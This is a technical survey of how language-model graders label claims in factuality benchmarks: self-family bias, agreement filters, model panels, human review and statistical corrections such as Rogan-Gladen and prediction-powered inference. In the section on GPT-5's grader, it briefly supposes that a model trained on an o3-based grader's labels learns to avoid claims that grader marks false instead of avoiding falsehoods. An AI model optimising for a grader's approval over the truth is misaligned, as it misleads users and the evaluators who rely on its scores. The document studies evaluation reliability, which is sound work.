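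In this comparison, o3's errors and preferences as a grader should have favored o3, because a model that checks its own claims is likely to miss some of its own mistakes. This bias would make gpt-5-thinking's lead look smaller than it is, so it doesn't undermine the result that gpt-5-thinking is more accurate than o3.

Training on the annotator's labels could have had the opposite effect. OpenAI used a score for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The card's section on hallucinations says that OpenAI trained the models to make fewer factual errors, but doesn't say what the training signal was. If the signal came from a grader based on o3, gpt-5-thinking may have learned to avoid claims that o3 labels false, which is not quite the same as avoiding false claims.

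Each o3 run that checked claims also received the original answer, so the answer's style could still influence the labels. Because o3 selected the claims to check, a false statement it did not select could not count against any model.

The same section reports no human check of o3's labels on the public prompts; the 75% figure applies to the grader in the first test. Repeating the test with an annotator from another developer, with its own search tool and no role in training GPT-5, would show whether the fivefold gap depends on o3. Such an annotator would be even more useful for comparing GPT-5 with other companies' models, because an OpenAI grader could favour one side. The factuality tests in the card include only OpenAI's models.

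By the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had added a test based on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It used the test again for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In the July and September cards, OpenAI reports whether a model's new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

The second measure makes the evaluation less circular, because a person found the original error and the annotator only has to recognise it in a new answer. But users flag only the errors they notice, so a plausible mistake that the whole model family makes may never enter the test. The test may also favour new models over old ones, because the conversations contain mistakes that earlier models made.

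The July card, like the September card, does not name a grader in its section on hallucinations or report a figure for agreement with people. The method has changed since GPT-5, but there is now less published validation of it.

### Telling accuracy from circularity

Retrieved evidence can correct many of the errors that an annotator shares with related models. Suppose a search settles 70% of a system's false claims and the annotator judges the other 30% from memory. If a related annotator accepts 60% of those remaining claims and an unrelated one accepts 40%, the related annotator misses 18% of all false claims and the unrelated one misses 12%. When 10% of the system's claims are false, the measured error rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2 points without search.

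Letting the annotator search works less well when the evaluated system can also browse, because both may rely on the same inaccurate page. An annotator from another developer could make the same mistake if it found that page. OpenAI's results without browsing are a better test of GPT-5 than the results with browsing, because the evaluated models had to answer from memory while o3 could look things up.

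A model family may also score well because its answers are accurate. To test this, researchers need claims from the family and from unrelated systems, labeled by experts who don't know which system wrote each claim. An annotator from the family and one from outside then label the same claims. If accuracy alone explains the family's score, the experts will find fewer false claims in its answers, and its annotator will not be unusually bad at catching them.

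An annotator may miss more of its own family's false claims because of circularity or because those claims are harder for any annotator. Researchers need an outside annotator to separate the two explanations. For example, suppose the family's annotator misses 30% of the family's false claims and 15% of other systems' false claims, while the outside annotator misses 20% and 15%. About 5 points of the 15-point gap then seem to reflect harder claims, and the other 10 suggest circularity. Researchers should make the same comparison for true claims, since an annotator can also raise its family's scores by wrongly rejecting fewer of the family's true claims.

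Further tests can help to identify the cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Present the same false claims as part of an unrelated system's answers | The family's annotator still accepts them |
| Preference for style | Have an unrelated model reword every claim, and hide the original answers | The gap shrinks |
| Training on the annotator's labels | Compare versions of the system from before and after that training | The gap grows |

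Finding enough false claims is expensive. To reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 false claims from each system. If only 4.5% of a system's claims are false, experts would have to check about 6,400 to find that many. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, this would cost about $48,000. Checking only the claims that at least one annotator marks as false would be much cheaper, but it would leave out every error that both annotators miss.

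## Combining several models and sending hard cases to people

Having experts check every claim is too expensive for most benchmarks, so developers look for signs that a machine-made label may be wrong. Two models may disagree about a claim, or one model may change its answer when asked again. Some kinds of label are also wrong more often than others. Developers can drop the doubtful claims or send them to a person. This works badly when models confidently make the same mistake, because there is no sign that the label is wrong.

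### Keeping only what two models agree on

*MUCH* is a test set for methods that estimate how certain a model is about each part of its answer. Four small models wrote 6,448 short answers in four European languages, and a program split these into about 34,100 claims, most only a few words long. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every claim correct or incorrect. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, which left 4,873 answers (76%) and 20,751 claims (61%).

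Two people labelled 511 claims from a random sample of the original answers and 865 claims from answers that survived the filter. Cohen's kappa was as follows:

| Annotators compared | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.753 | 1 (because of the filter) |
| Two people | 0.797 | 0.922 |
| Models and first person | not reported | 0.821 |
| Models and second person | not reported | 0.848 |

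The people agreed with each other more after filtering, so the filter removed claims that people also find difficult. It's harder to say how much the filter improved the labels, because there is no comparison between the models and people before filtering.

The remaining errors are more common than the high kappas make them seem. The models' shared label differed from a person's about twice as often as the two people differed from each other. If about 30% of the claims are incorrect, as the published error rates suggest, these kappas imply that both models contradicted both people on roughly 5% of claims, and the filter can't catch those cases.

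Both models come from OpenAI, so they are likely to share some errors. They also read the same three short excerpts from one Wikipedia page, along with the page's summary box. The human annotators could consult any Wikipedia page, and many of the remaining disagreements were about claims that the original page did not settle. Given the same evidence, a second model from another developer would probably have had trouble with those claims too.

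The benefit of this kind of filter depends on how often the models are wrong together. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of claims correctly:

| Claims that both get wrong | Claims they agree on | Accuracy of the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 8% | 96% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 90.0% |

High agreement between two models can look reassuring, but if their accuracy stays the same, more agreement means that the filter removes fewer errors.

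### What the filter removes

Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. The answers that *MUCH* dropped averaged about 8.5 claims, compared with 4.3 for those it kept. Longer answers have more chances to contain a dispute, so the filter removes them more often.

A kappa of 0.753 implies that the two models disagreed on at most about 13% of all claims. At least two-thirds of the 13,400 lost claims were therefore not in dispute and were dropped only because they were in the same answer as a disputed claim. Dropping only the disputed claims would have kept the others but left gaps in the answers.

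The filter also removed answers from the four models at different rates. It kept about 84% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B but only 69% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Among the answers it kept, 77% of Gemma's and 49% of Llama's contain an error, a gap of 28 points. Nearly every dropped answer had at least one claim that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 marked incorrect. If every dropped answer contained an error, the error rates across all answers would be 81% and 65%, a gap of only 16 points. The error rates in the filtered set are therefore a poor measure of these models' accuracy.

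Dropping disputed claims usually makes a benchmark easier too. Suppose two fact-checkers are both right on 97.5% of easy claims, but one is right on 60% of the hard claims and the other on 80%. If a fifth of the claims are hard, they score 90% and 94%. If dropping disputed claims removes 5% of the easy claims and 40% of the hard ones, their scores rise to 92.4% and 95.1%, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.7.

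*MUCH* aims to remove ambiguous claims so that they don't distort later evaluations. This is sensible when a claim has no clear answer. But two models can also disagree because a claim is difficult and only one of them got it right, and a good test needs difficult claims.

### Asking the same model again

A developer can also look for inconsistency within one model. In *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 decided whether sentences from political speeches contained a checkable factual claim, though not whether the claim was true. It judged each sentence three ways. First, it answered directly. Second, it separated the facts from the opinions before answering. Third, it argued both sides and judged the arguments twice, with their order swapped the second time.

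The test set had 816 sentences from speeches by US governors. Two PhD students labelled them separately and then resolved their disagreements to produce the reference labels.

| Sentences | Share of the test set | GPT-4's accuracy | Average expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments agreed | 48.78% | 98.49% | 94.85% |
| Some judgments differed | 51.22% | 74.64% | 90.79% |
| All | 100% | 86.27% | 92.77% |

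GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts on the sentences it labelled consistently, even though the experts had produced the reference labels. It was much less accurate on the rest. If GPT-4 labelled the consistent sentences and one expert labelled the others, the combined accuracy would be about 94.6%. This is slightly higher than if one expert labelled everything, and the expert would do about half the work.

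The variety of the prompts seems to have been important. Ni and colleagues also ran the direct prompt 11 times, with GPT-4 generating new reasoning each time. All 11 answers agreed on 58% of the sentences, but only 84.18% of these unanimous labels were correct. Repeating one prompt mainly removes random variation, so a consistent error about what counts as a checkable claim can appear in all 11 answers.

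Even varied prompts are of limited use for judging whether a claim is true. The speech contained everything GPT-4 needed to recognise a checkable claim, but a model can't work out an obscure date just because the prompts vary. It has to know the date or look it up.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label answers as factual or not, to train a small error detector. For short questions, GPT-5 mini first compared the answer with a reference answer. If it found an error, it judged the answer again from its own knowledge, and the researchers discarded the answer if the second verdict was "factual".

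They tested this procedure on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, which has human labels. After 147 discards, GPT-5 mini agreed with people on 95.3% of the remaining 1,853. It missed 4 of the 873 answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 83 of the 980 that people considered right. The discards may have raised its score. If people considered all 147 discarded answers right, agreement on the full set would have been 88.3%.

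However, Fujikawa and Sato also used LongFact prompts, which have no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini relied on its own knowledge in both passes. They point out that the TruthfulQA result therefore doesn't show that the LongFact labels are accurate. The second pass led them to discard 18% to 25% of the answers on SQuAD, a set of short questions with reference answers, but only 1.4% to 6.6% on LongFact. They attribute the low LongFact rate to the two passes using the same knowledge, so it shouldn't be read as a sign of better labels.

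Some of the LongFact labels look implausible. GPT-5 mini found errors in only 35 of 981 answers by Llama-3.3-70B, though the answers averaged about 980 tokens (word fragments). If each answer made 40 claims and errors were independent, that rate would mean fewer than one claim in a thousand was false. OpenAI's grader found errors in 4.5% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking, a much stronger model, though on different prompts. GPT-5 mini probably missed many errors or ignored small ones when it judged a whole answer at once.

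The second pass could not have found these missed errors, because GPT-5 mini rechecked only the answers that it had already rejected.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

People can correct doubtful labels instead of discarding them. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims from long answers as true, false or unverifiable. About 90% of the model's "true" labels matched human labels, but only about 40% of its other labels did. Six students therefore rechecked every claim it had labelled false or unverifiable.

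The students rechecked 359 of the 1,782 claims in Llama 3B's answers, and accuracy on a sample of 100 claims rose from 78% to 91%. The final label counts imply that they changed about 200 of the 359 labels to "true", so the model had mostly been too strict. Across two sets of answers, the six students rechecked 599 claims. Each student worked for about three hours, or roughly two minutes per claim.

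But no one rechecked the other 1,423 claims, which the model had labelled true. If 10% of those labels are wrong, about 140 of these claims are false or unverifiable. The review left only about 160 claims labelled false or unverifiable, so nearly half of the false or unverifiable claims in the dataset may be labelled true. The 10% comes from a small sample, so the real number of mislabelled claims could be anywhere from half to almost twice the estimated 140.

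This matters for a benchmark that tests whether fact-checkers can find errors, because a good fact-checker would flag many of the 140 claims and lose points for it. Audit-then-score, which reopens only disputed claims, has a similar weakness. Fadeeva and colleagues had limited hours, and rechecking the least reliable labels was the best way to raise overall accuracy. To find more of the false claims, they would also have had to check some of the "true" labels.

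Human review also introduces errors. Two annotators agreed on 87% of the 100 sampled claims, with a kappa of only 0.55, so the 91% accuracy is uncertain.

### Similar accuracy, different labels

Two annotator models with similar accuracy do not necessarily produce similar labels, which matters to a developer who uses just one. Godbole and Jia (2025) found this in *Verify with Caution*, where they ran five checkers on 14 datasets in which people had judged whether a supplied document supports a claim. The two best checkers were GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, a small open model, with average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%.

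Godbole and Jia took all the claims that at least one of the two checkers labelled unsupported and calculated the share that both did. This share was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A researcher studying a system's mistakes could therefore get a very different list of them depending on the checker.

The checkers also differed in strictness. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B had nearly the reverse rates, and so the same balanced accuracy. Neither checker was always stricter than the other.

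These differences carry over to benchmark scores. On one set of interview summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated by 12.3 points how much room the systems had to improve, while a smaller checker, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, overestimated it by 11.2 points. When one unsupported claim made a whole summary count as wrong, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

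The effect on rankings was smaller. On the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4-turbo was wrong in 26% of pairs about whether the two systems differed significantly, and Bespoke-7B was wrong in 20%. But no checker reversed a significant difference that people had found.

### When a panel helps

A majority vote among several models should be more accurate than any one of them, since models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Voting helps with claims that each model is more likely to get right than wrong, but it makes the labels worse for claims that most models get wrong.

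Suppose five models each label 90% of ordinary claims and 20% of popular myths correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent. If a tenth of the claims are myths, a single model labels 83% of all claims correctly and a majority vote labels 90% correctly. But on the myths, majority voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 6%. The benchmark has fewer errors overall, and most of those that remain favour any evaluated system that repeats the same myths.

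Researchers summarise how much a panel's errors overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main dataset, ρ was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would give only about 2.6.

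All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 9% of those labels were wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from the choice of items, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. A model that differs from the majority of people on such an item isn't necessarily wrong.

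On the main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The best model is a demanding baseline, because a developer without reference labels doesn't know which model is best. A model picked at random would be right on only 67.5% of the main dataset on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

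Models from different developers don't necessarily make a more independent panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers in two collections, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The last two columns show how often each panel's majority was right:

| Panel | Effective votes on RewardBench | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
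| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At that rate, two models that are each wrong on 8% of items are both wrong on about 5%. Keeping only the items they agree on would raise accuracy from 92% to about 95%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

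The small models' errors correlated little with those of the leading models, so adding the small models increased the number of effective votes, but it did not always improve the result. On RewardBench, the small models were right only 66% of the time on average, and the full panel did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the small models' average accuracy (65%) was close to that of the leading models (68%), the full panel did best. Its lead over GPT, Claude and Grok was about 10 of 300 pairs, which could be due to chance.

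A mixed panel is therefore most useful when its members are about equally accurate and tend to be wrong about different claims. It can also reduce, but not eliminate, the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured.

More elaborate voting rules have not helped much with factuality. Hossain and colleagues tried two methods that give less credit to agreement among models with related errors. On eight datasets with human factuality labels, neither produced more accurate labels than a simple majority vote. Giving the models different search tools may help more, because they would be less likely to rely on the same web page.

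## Correcting scores with a small set of human labels

Panels and human review are used to make each label more accurate. But a benchmark that measures how often a model makes false claims only needs the overall share of false claims to be accurate. A developer can correct that figure without fixing individual labels by having people label a small sample and measuring how the language model annotator errs on it.

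### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An annotator labels a claim false either because it caught a false claim or because it wrongly flagged a true one. If p is the true share of false claims, the reported share is

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

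Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With Factcheck-GPT's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.71, a model with 28% false claims gets a reported rate of 43.28%, and a model with 5% gets 31.55%. The formula recovers both true rates:

(0.4328 + 0.71 − 1) / 0.51 = 0.1428 / 0.51 = 28%

(0.3155 + 0.71 − 1) / 0.51 = 0.0255 / 0.51 = 5%

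The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the developer of the more accurate model believes the specificity is 0.74, the corrected rate is 10%, twice the real figure. With a specificity of 0.68, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. When 5% of claims are false, an error in the specificity matters 19 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity, because there are 19 true claims for every false one.

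The denominator is Youden's J. When J is close to zero, the annotator flags true and false claims almost equally often, so its labels carry little information. Dividing by such a small J also magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one point becomes about two points when J is 0.51 and ten when J is 0.1.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case where the correction was useless. An automated check on a food-ordering chatbot passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the check reported a defect rate of zero, the correction formula could only return zero or less. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, although the language model behind it had often noted the problems.

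Zhang and colleagues also show that the corrected rate of problems depends heavily on the check's specificity, which nobody has measured. If a check reports problems in 10% of cases and its sensitivity is 0.20, the corrected rate is 50% with a specificity of 1, 33% with a specificity of 0.95, and zero with a specificity of 0.90.

### The cost of estimating the error rates

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and an honest interval includes the uncertainty in both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, give a formula for such an interval. If people label m randomly chosen claims and the annotator labels an unlimited number, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

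[p × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity × (1 − specificity)] / (m × J²)

The correction removes the annotator's bias, but here it gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. For the model with 28% false claims and 100 human labels, the corrected 95% interval is 28% plus or minus 17 points. Simply counting the false claims among the same 100, without using the annotator, would give a margin of about 9 points.

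The annotator has to be quite accurate before the correction beats simple counting. By the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, an annotator with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both if half of the claims are false, about 87% if 28% are false, and about 96% if 5% are false.

In a test of seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, none was accurate enough to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, another collection of compared answers.

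*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found much the same with exam questions. Eight models judged each other's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. These results understate the work the correction requires, because they leave out finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

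An uncorrected score is still worse, because its confidence interval can be narrow and miss the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 answers to score and 200 human labels. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

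### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The developer averages the annotator's labels over many claims, then adds the average difference between the human label and the annotator's label on a small random sample of those claims.

Suppose the model labels 43.3% of 10,000 claims false. People label a sample of 100 from the 10,000 and find 27 false, while the model labelled 42 of the same 100 false. The human rate is 15 points lower, so the corrected rate for the full set is 43.3 − 15 = 28.3%. This is the human figure of 27% plus 1.3 points, because the model flagged 43.3% of the full set but 42% of the sample.

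That adjustment is too large if the annotator is poor, since many of the extra flagged claims are actually true. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore multiplies it by a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (annotator's rate overall − annotator's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the annotator has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. In this example the best λ is about 0.42, which gives 27.5%. With a poor judge, ordinary PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), which evaluates systems that answer from retrieved documents, also introduces λ for this reason.

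The following margins are for a model with 28% false claims, 100 human labels and unlimited annotator labels:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.71 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.8 points | ±8.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±16.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| PPI | ±9.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±7.8 points | ±4.2 points |

The choice of method makes little difference when the annotator is very good, but when it is mediocre, only tuned PPI does better than the human labels alone.

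Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than ordinary PPI unless the annotator is perfect. Rogan-Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the annotator's error rates and ignores how many claims in the sample people found false. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for binary labels, tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples.

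In their simulations with 2,000 items, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as tuned PPI's when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three rival models on Chatbot Arena, with human votes for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. They recommend tuned PPI or an equivalent method.

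However, a tenth of the comparisons is only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula, applied to those votes alone, would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the two judge models seem to have added no precision. The best λ also has to be estimated from the same few labels, which adds some uncertainty that the large-sample theory leaves out.

### What each method assumes

PPI needs no assumption about the annotator's error rates, but people have to label a random sample of the claims being scored. Rogan-Gladen can use a labeled sample with a different share of false claims from the set being scored, as long as the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

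Suppose a developer measures the annotator's errors on the model with 28% false claims, then uses the annotator to score the model with 5%. The annotator's error rates are the same on both models. Rogan-Gladen correctly estimates the second model's rate as 5%. PPI subtracts the 15.3 points by which the annotator overstated the first model's rate, so it corrects the second model's score from 31.6% to only 16.3%.

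Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, they held accuracy at 50% in the scored answers and varied it from 25% to 75% in the human-labelled ones. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not. Their advice doesn't contradict that of Chen and colleagues, who assumed the human-labelled items were a random sample of the items being scored.

Reusing one set of human labels for every new model would save a lot of money, but it works only if the annotator's error rates are the same for every model. They may differ for models in the annotator's own family. In the earlier example, the annotator missed more false claims from its own family's model, so the measured rate of false claims was 9.7% for that model and 11.7% for an unrelated one, although the true rate was 10% for both. Correcting both figures with the annotator's error rates on the unrelated model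 gives 7.7% and 10%, which widens the gap from 2 points to 2.3 when it should be zero.

### When two systems share a calibration

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why. When two systems share the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen difference between them is

corrected gap = reported gap / J

For any annotator better than chance, J is positive and at most 1, so a shared correction can enlarge the reported gap but never reverse it. If the annotator ranks two systems in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too, usually by a larger margin. Fiedler proves that PPI doesn't avoid the problem. Adjusting PPI so that it stays unbiased when systems share a calibration turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

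Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
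|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the result still looked statistically certain. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to use even with twice as many labels. Only tuned PPI got the direction right, and it used the same number of labels as the shared correction. It overstated the lead, perhaps because of an unlucky split of the questions, since PPI is unbiased over random samples.

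Family preference did not cause this failure. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 accepted almost the same shares (98% and 75%), even though Gemma 3 is from its own family. An annotator's error rates can evidently differ between two systems for reasons unrelated to model family.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, before sharing a calibration. The check clearly flagged a problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Even so, the shared correction in mathematics put Gemma 3 significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. The check also requires human labels for every system, so sharing a calibration saves less labeling.

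Tuned PPI with a separate human-labeled random sample from each system is therefore the safer default for comparing models. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when a developer has already measured an excellent annotator's error rates on many similar systems and has no human labels for the new one.

### The limit on savings

The annotator's labels can account for only part of the variation in the human labels. That part is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. With unlimited annotator labels, a developer knows the average of this part almost exactly, and the human sample has to settle only the remaining 1 − ρ². The variance of tuned PPI is therefore

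p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) / m

Without the annotator it would be p(1 − p) / m, so the annotator multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). For labels with two values,

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / [w(1 − w)]

where w is the reported rate. In the example with 28% false claims, w is 43.3% and J is 0.51, so ρ is about 0.46 and 100 human labels are worth about 127. For the model with 5% false claims, ρ falls to 0.24 and they are worth only 106.

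Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if the labels are binary, the human sample is random, and the method uses only the labels. They also prove that the gain is at most a factor of two when the annotator's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's.

A model's accuracy on claims is the share of its claims that are true. A labeller that calls every claim true agrees with the correct labels at exactly that rate. The theorem therefore applies to any annotator whose raw agreement is no higher than this useless labeller's.

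The limit of two follows from the precision of the annotator's "false" labels. If raw agreement is no higher than the share of true claims, the annotator wrongly flags at least as many true claims as it catches false ones, so at most half of its "false" labels are correct. For an annotator better than chance,

ρ² = (sensitivity − w) / (1 − w) × (precision − p) / (1 − p)

The first fraction is at most 1 and the second is at most the precision, so ρ² cannot exceed one half and 1 / (1 − ρ²) cannot exceed 2.

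The condition for the limit is easy to meet when the evaluated model is accurate. If 4.5% of a model's claims are false, the rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking using its grader, the limit applies unless the annotator agrees with the correct labels on more than 95.5% of claims. Even an annotator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make 100 human labels only as informative as about 181 for a model with 5% false claims, compared with 444 for a model with 28%.

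In practice the gains are often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that the effective sample size more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, it less than doubled for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge. They note that in earlier studies of model evaluation, PPI rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%.

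An annotator that gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict does somewhat better. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, the factor was slightly above two for the weaker Llama-3-70B but below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit is higher if checking is easier than answering. According to Dorner and colleagues, an annotator that makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε, so one that makes half as many mistakes could multiply it by up to four. Fact-checking with a search engine may be such a case, because looking up a given claim is often easier than recalling the fact. This advantage shrinks when the evaluated model can also search.

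### Getting more from each human label

The limit assumes that people label a random sample, so choosing claims differently can help. One way is to group answers by the evaluated model's stated confidence and sample from each group in proportion to its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated this for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This improvement is equivalent to adding roughly a quarter more labels, and the method needs no judge. Sampling the same number of answers from each group was worse than random sampling, with an error of 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few groups.

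*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends an item to a person more often when the human label is harder to predict. The method weights each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which prevents the selection from biasing the result. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

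Both figures are high because these intervals remain valid even if the developer checks the result continually and stops when it is precise enough. If the developer fixes the number of labels in advance, which is possible for most benchmarks, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most 385 human labels on randomly chosen items and no model annotator.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accepts a little bias in exchange for less random error. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. On toxicity and safety data, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as 10% more human labels would. Applying the method separately to groups of items with similar judge confidence lowered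 the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues chose the ranges from the same labels they used for the estimate, which their theory doesn't cover.

Every correction needs more human labels when "not enough evidence" is a separate label. With three labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction requires estimates of six independent error rates instead of two, and enough examples of each true label. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories if they have too few examples.

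### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they move the score toward what people would have reported, including their mistakes. If 10% of a model's claims are false and people mislabel 10% of each kind, as in an earlier example, they label 18% of the claims false. Even if a language model annotator is flawless and reports 10%, both PPI and Rogan-Gladen change that score to 18% with enough human labels.

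Collecting more human labels narrows the confidence interval but does not correct bias from labeling mistakes. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an estimate of that share from 100 correct human labels is typically off by about 2 points. If people mislabel 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the estimate is about 9 points too high, however many claims they label. A developer with a limited budget should therefore prefer fewer, more careful labels, and adjudicate some of the claims on which people and the model annotator agree as well as those on which they disagree.

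Most of the statistical items below come from Fiedler's checklist for evaluations with a judge model. Factuality benchmarks also need to describe how people and the annotator reached their labels. A paper should report:

- the raw and corrected rates, and the correction method;
- how many claims and answers people labelled, from which systems, and how the researchers chose them;
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each evaluated system, with intervals;
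- for comparisons, the difference in J between the systems, and whether they shared a calibration;
- an interval for the corrected score that includes the uncertainty from the human sample and treats claims from the same answer as related;
- who labelled the claims, what evidence they could use, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements;
- the annotator's model, prompt and search tools, the date of the labels, and any family or training link to an evaluated system.
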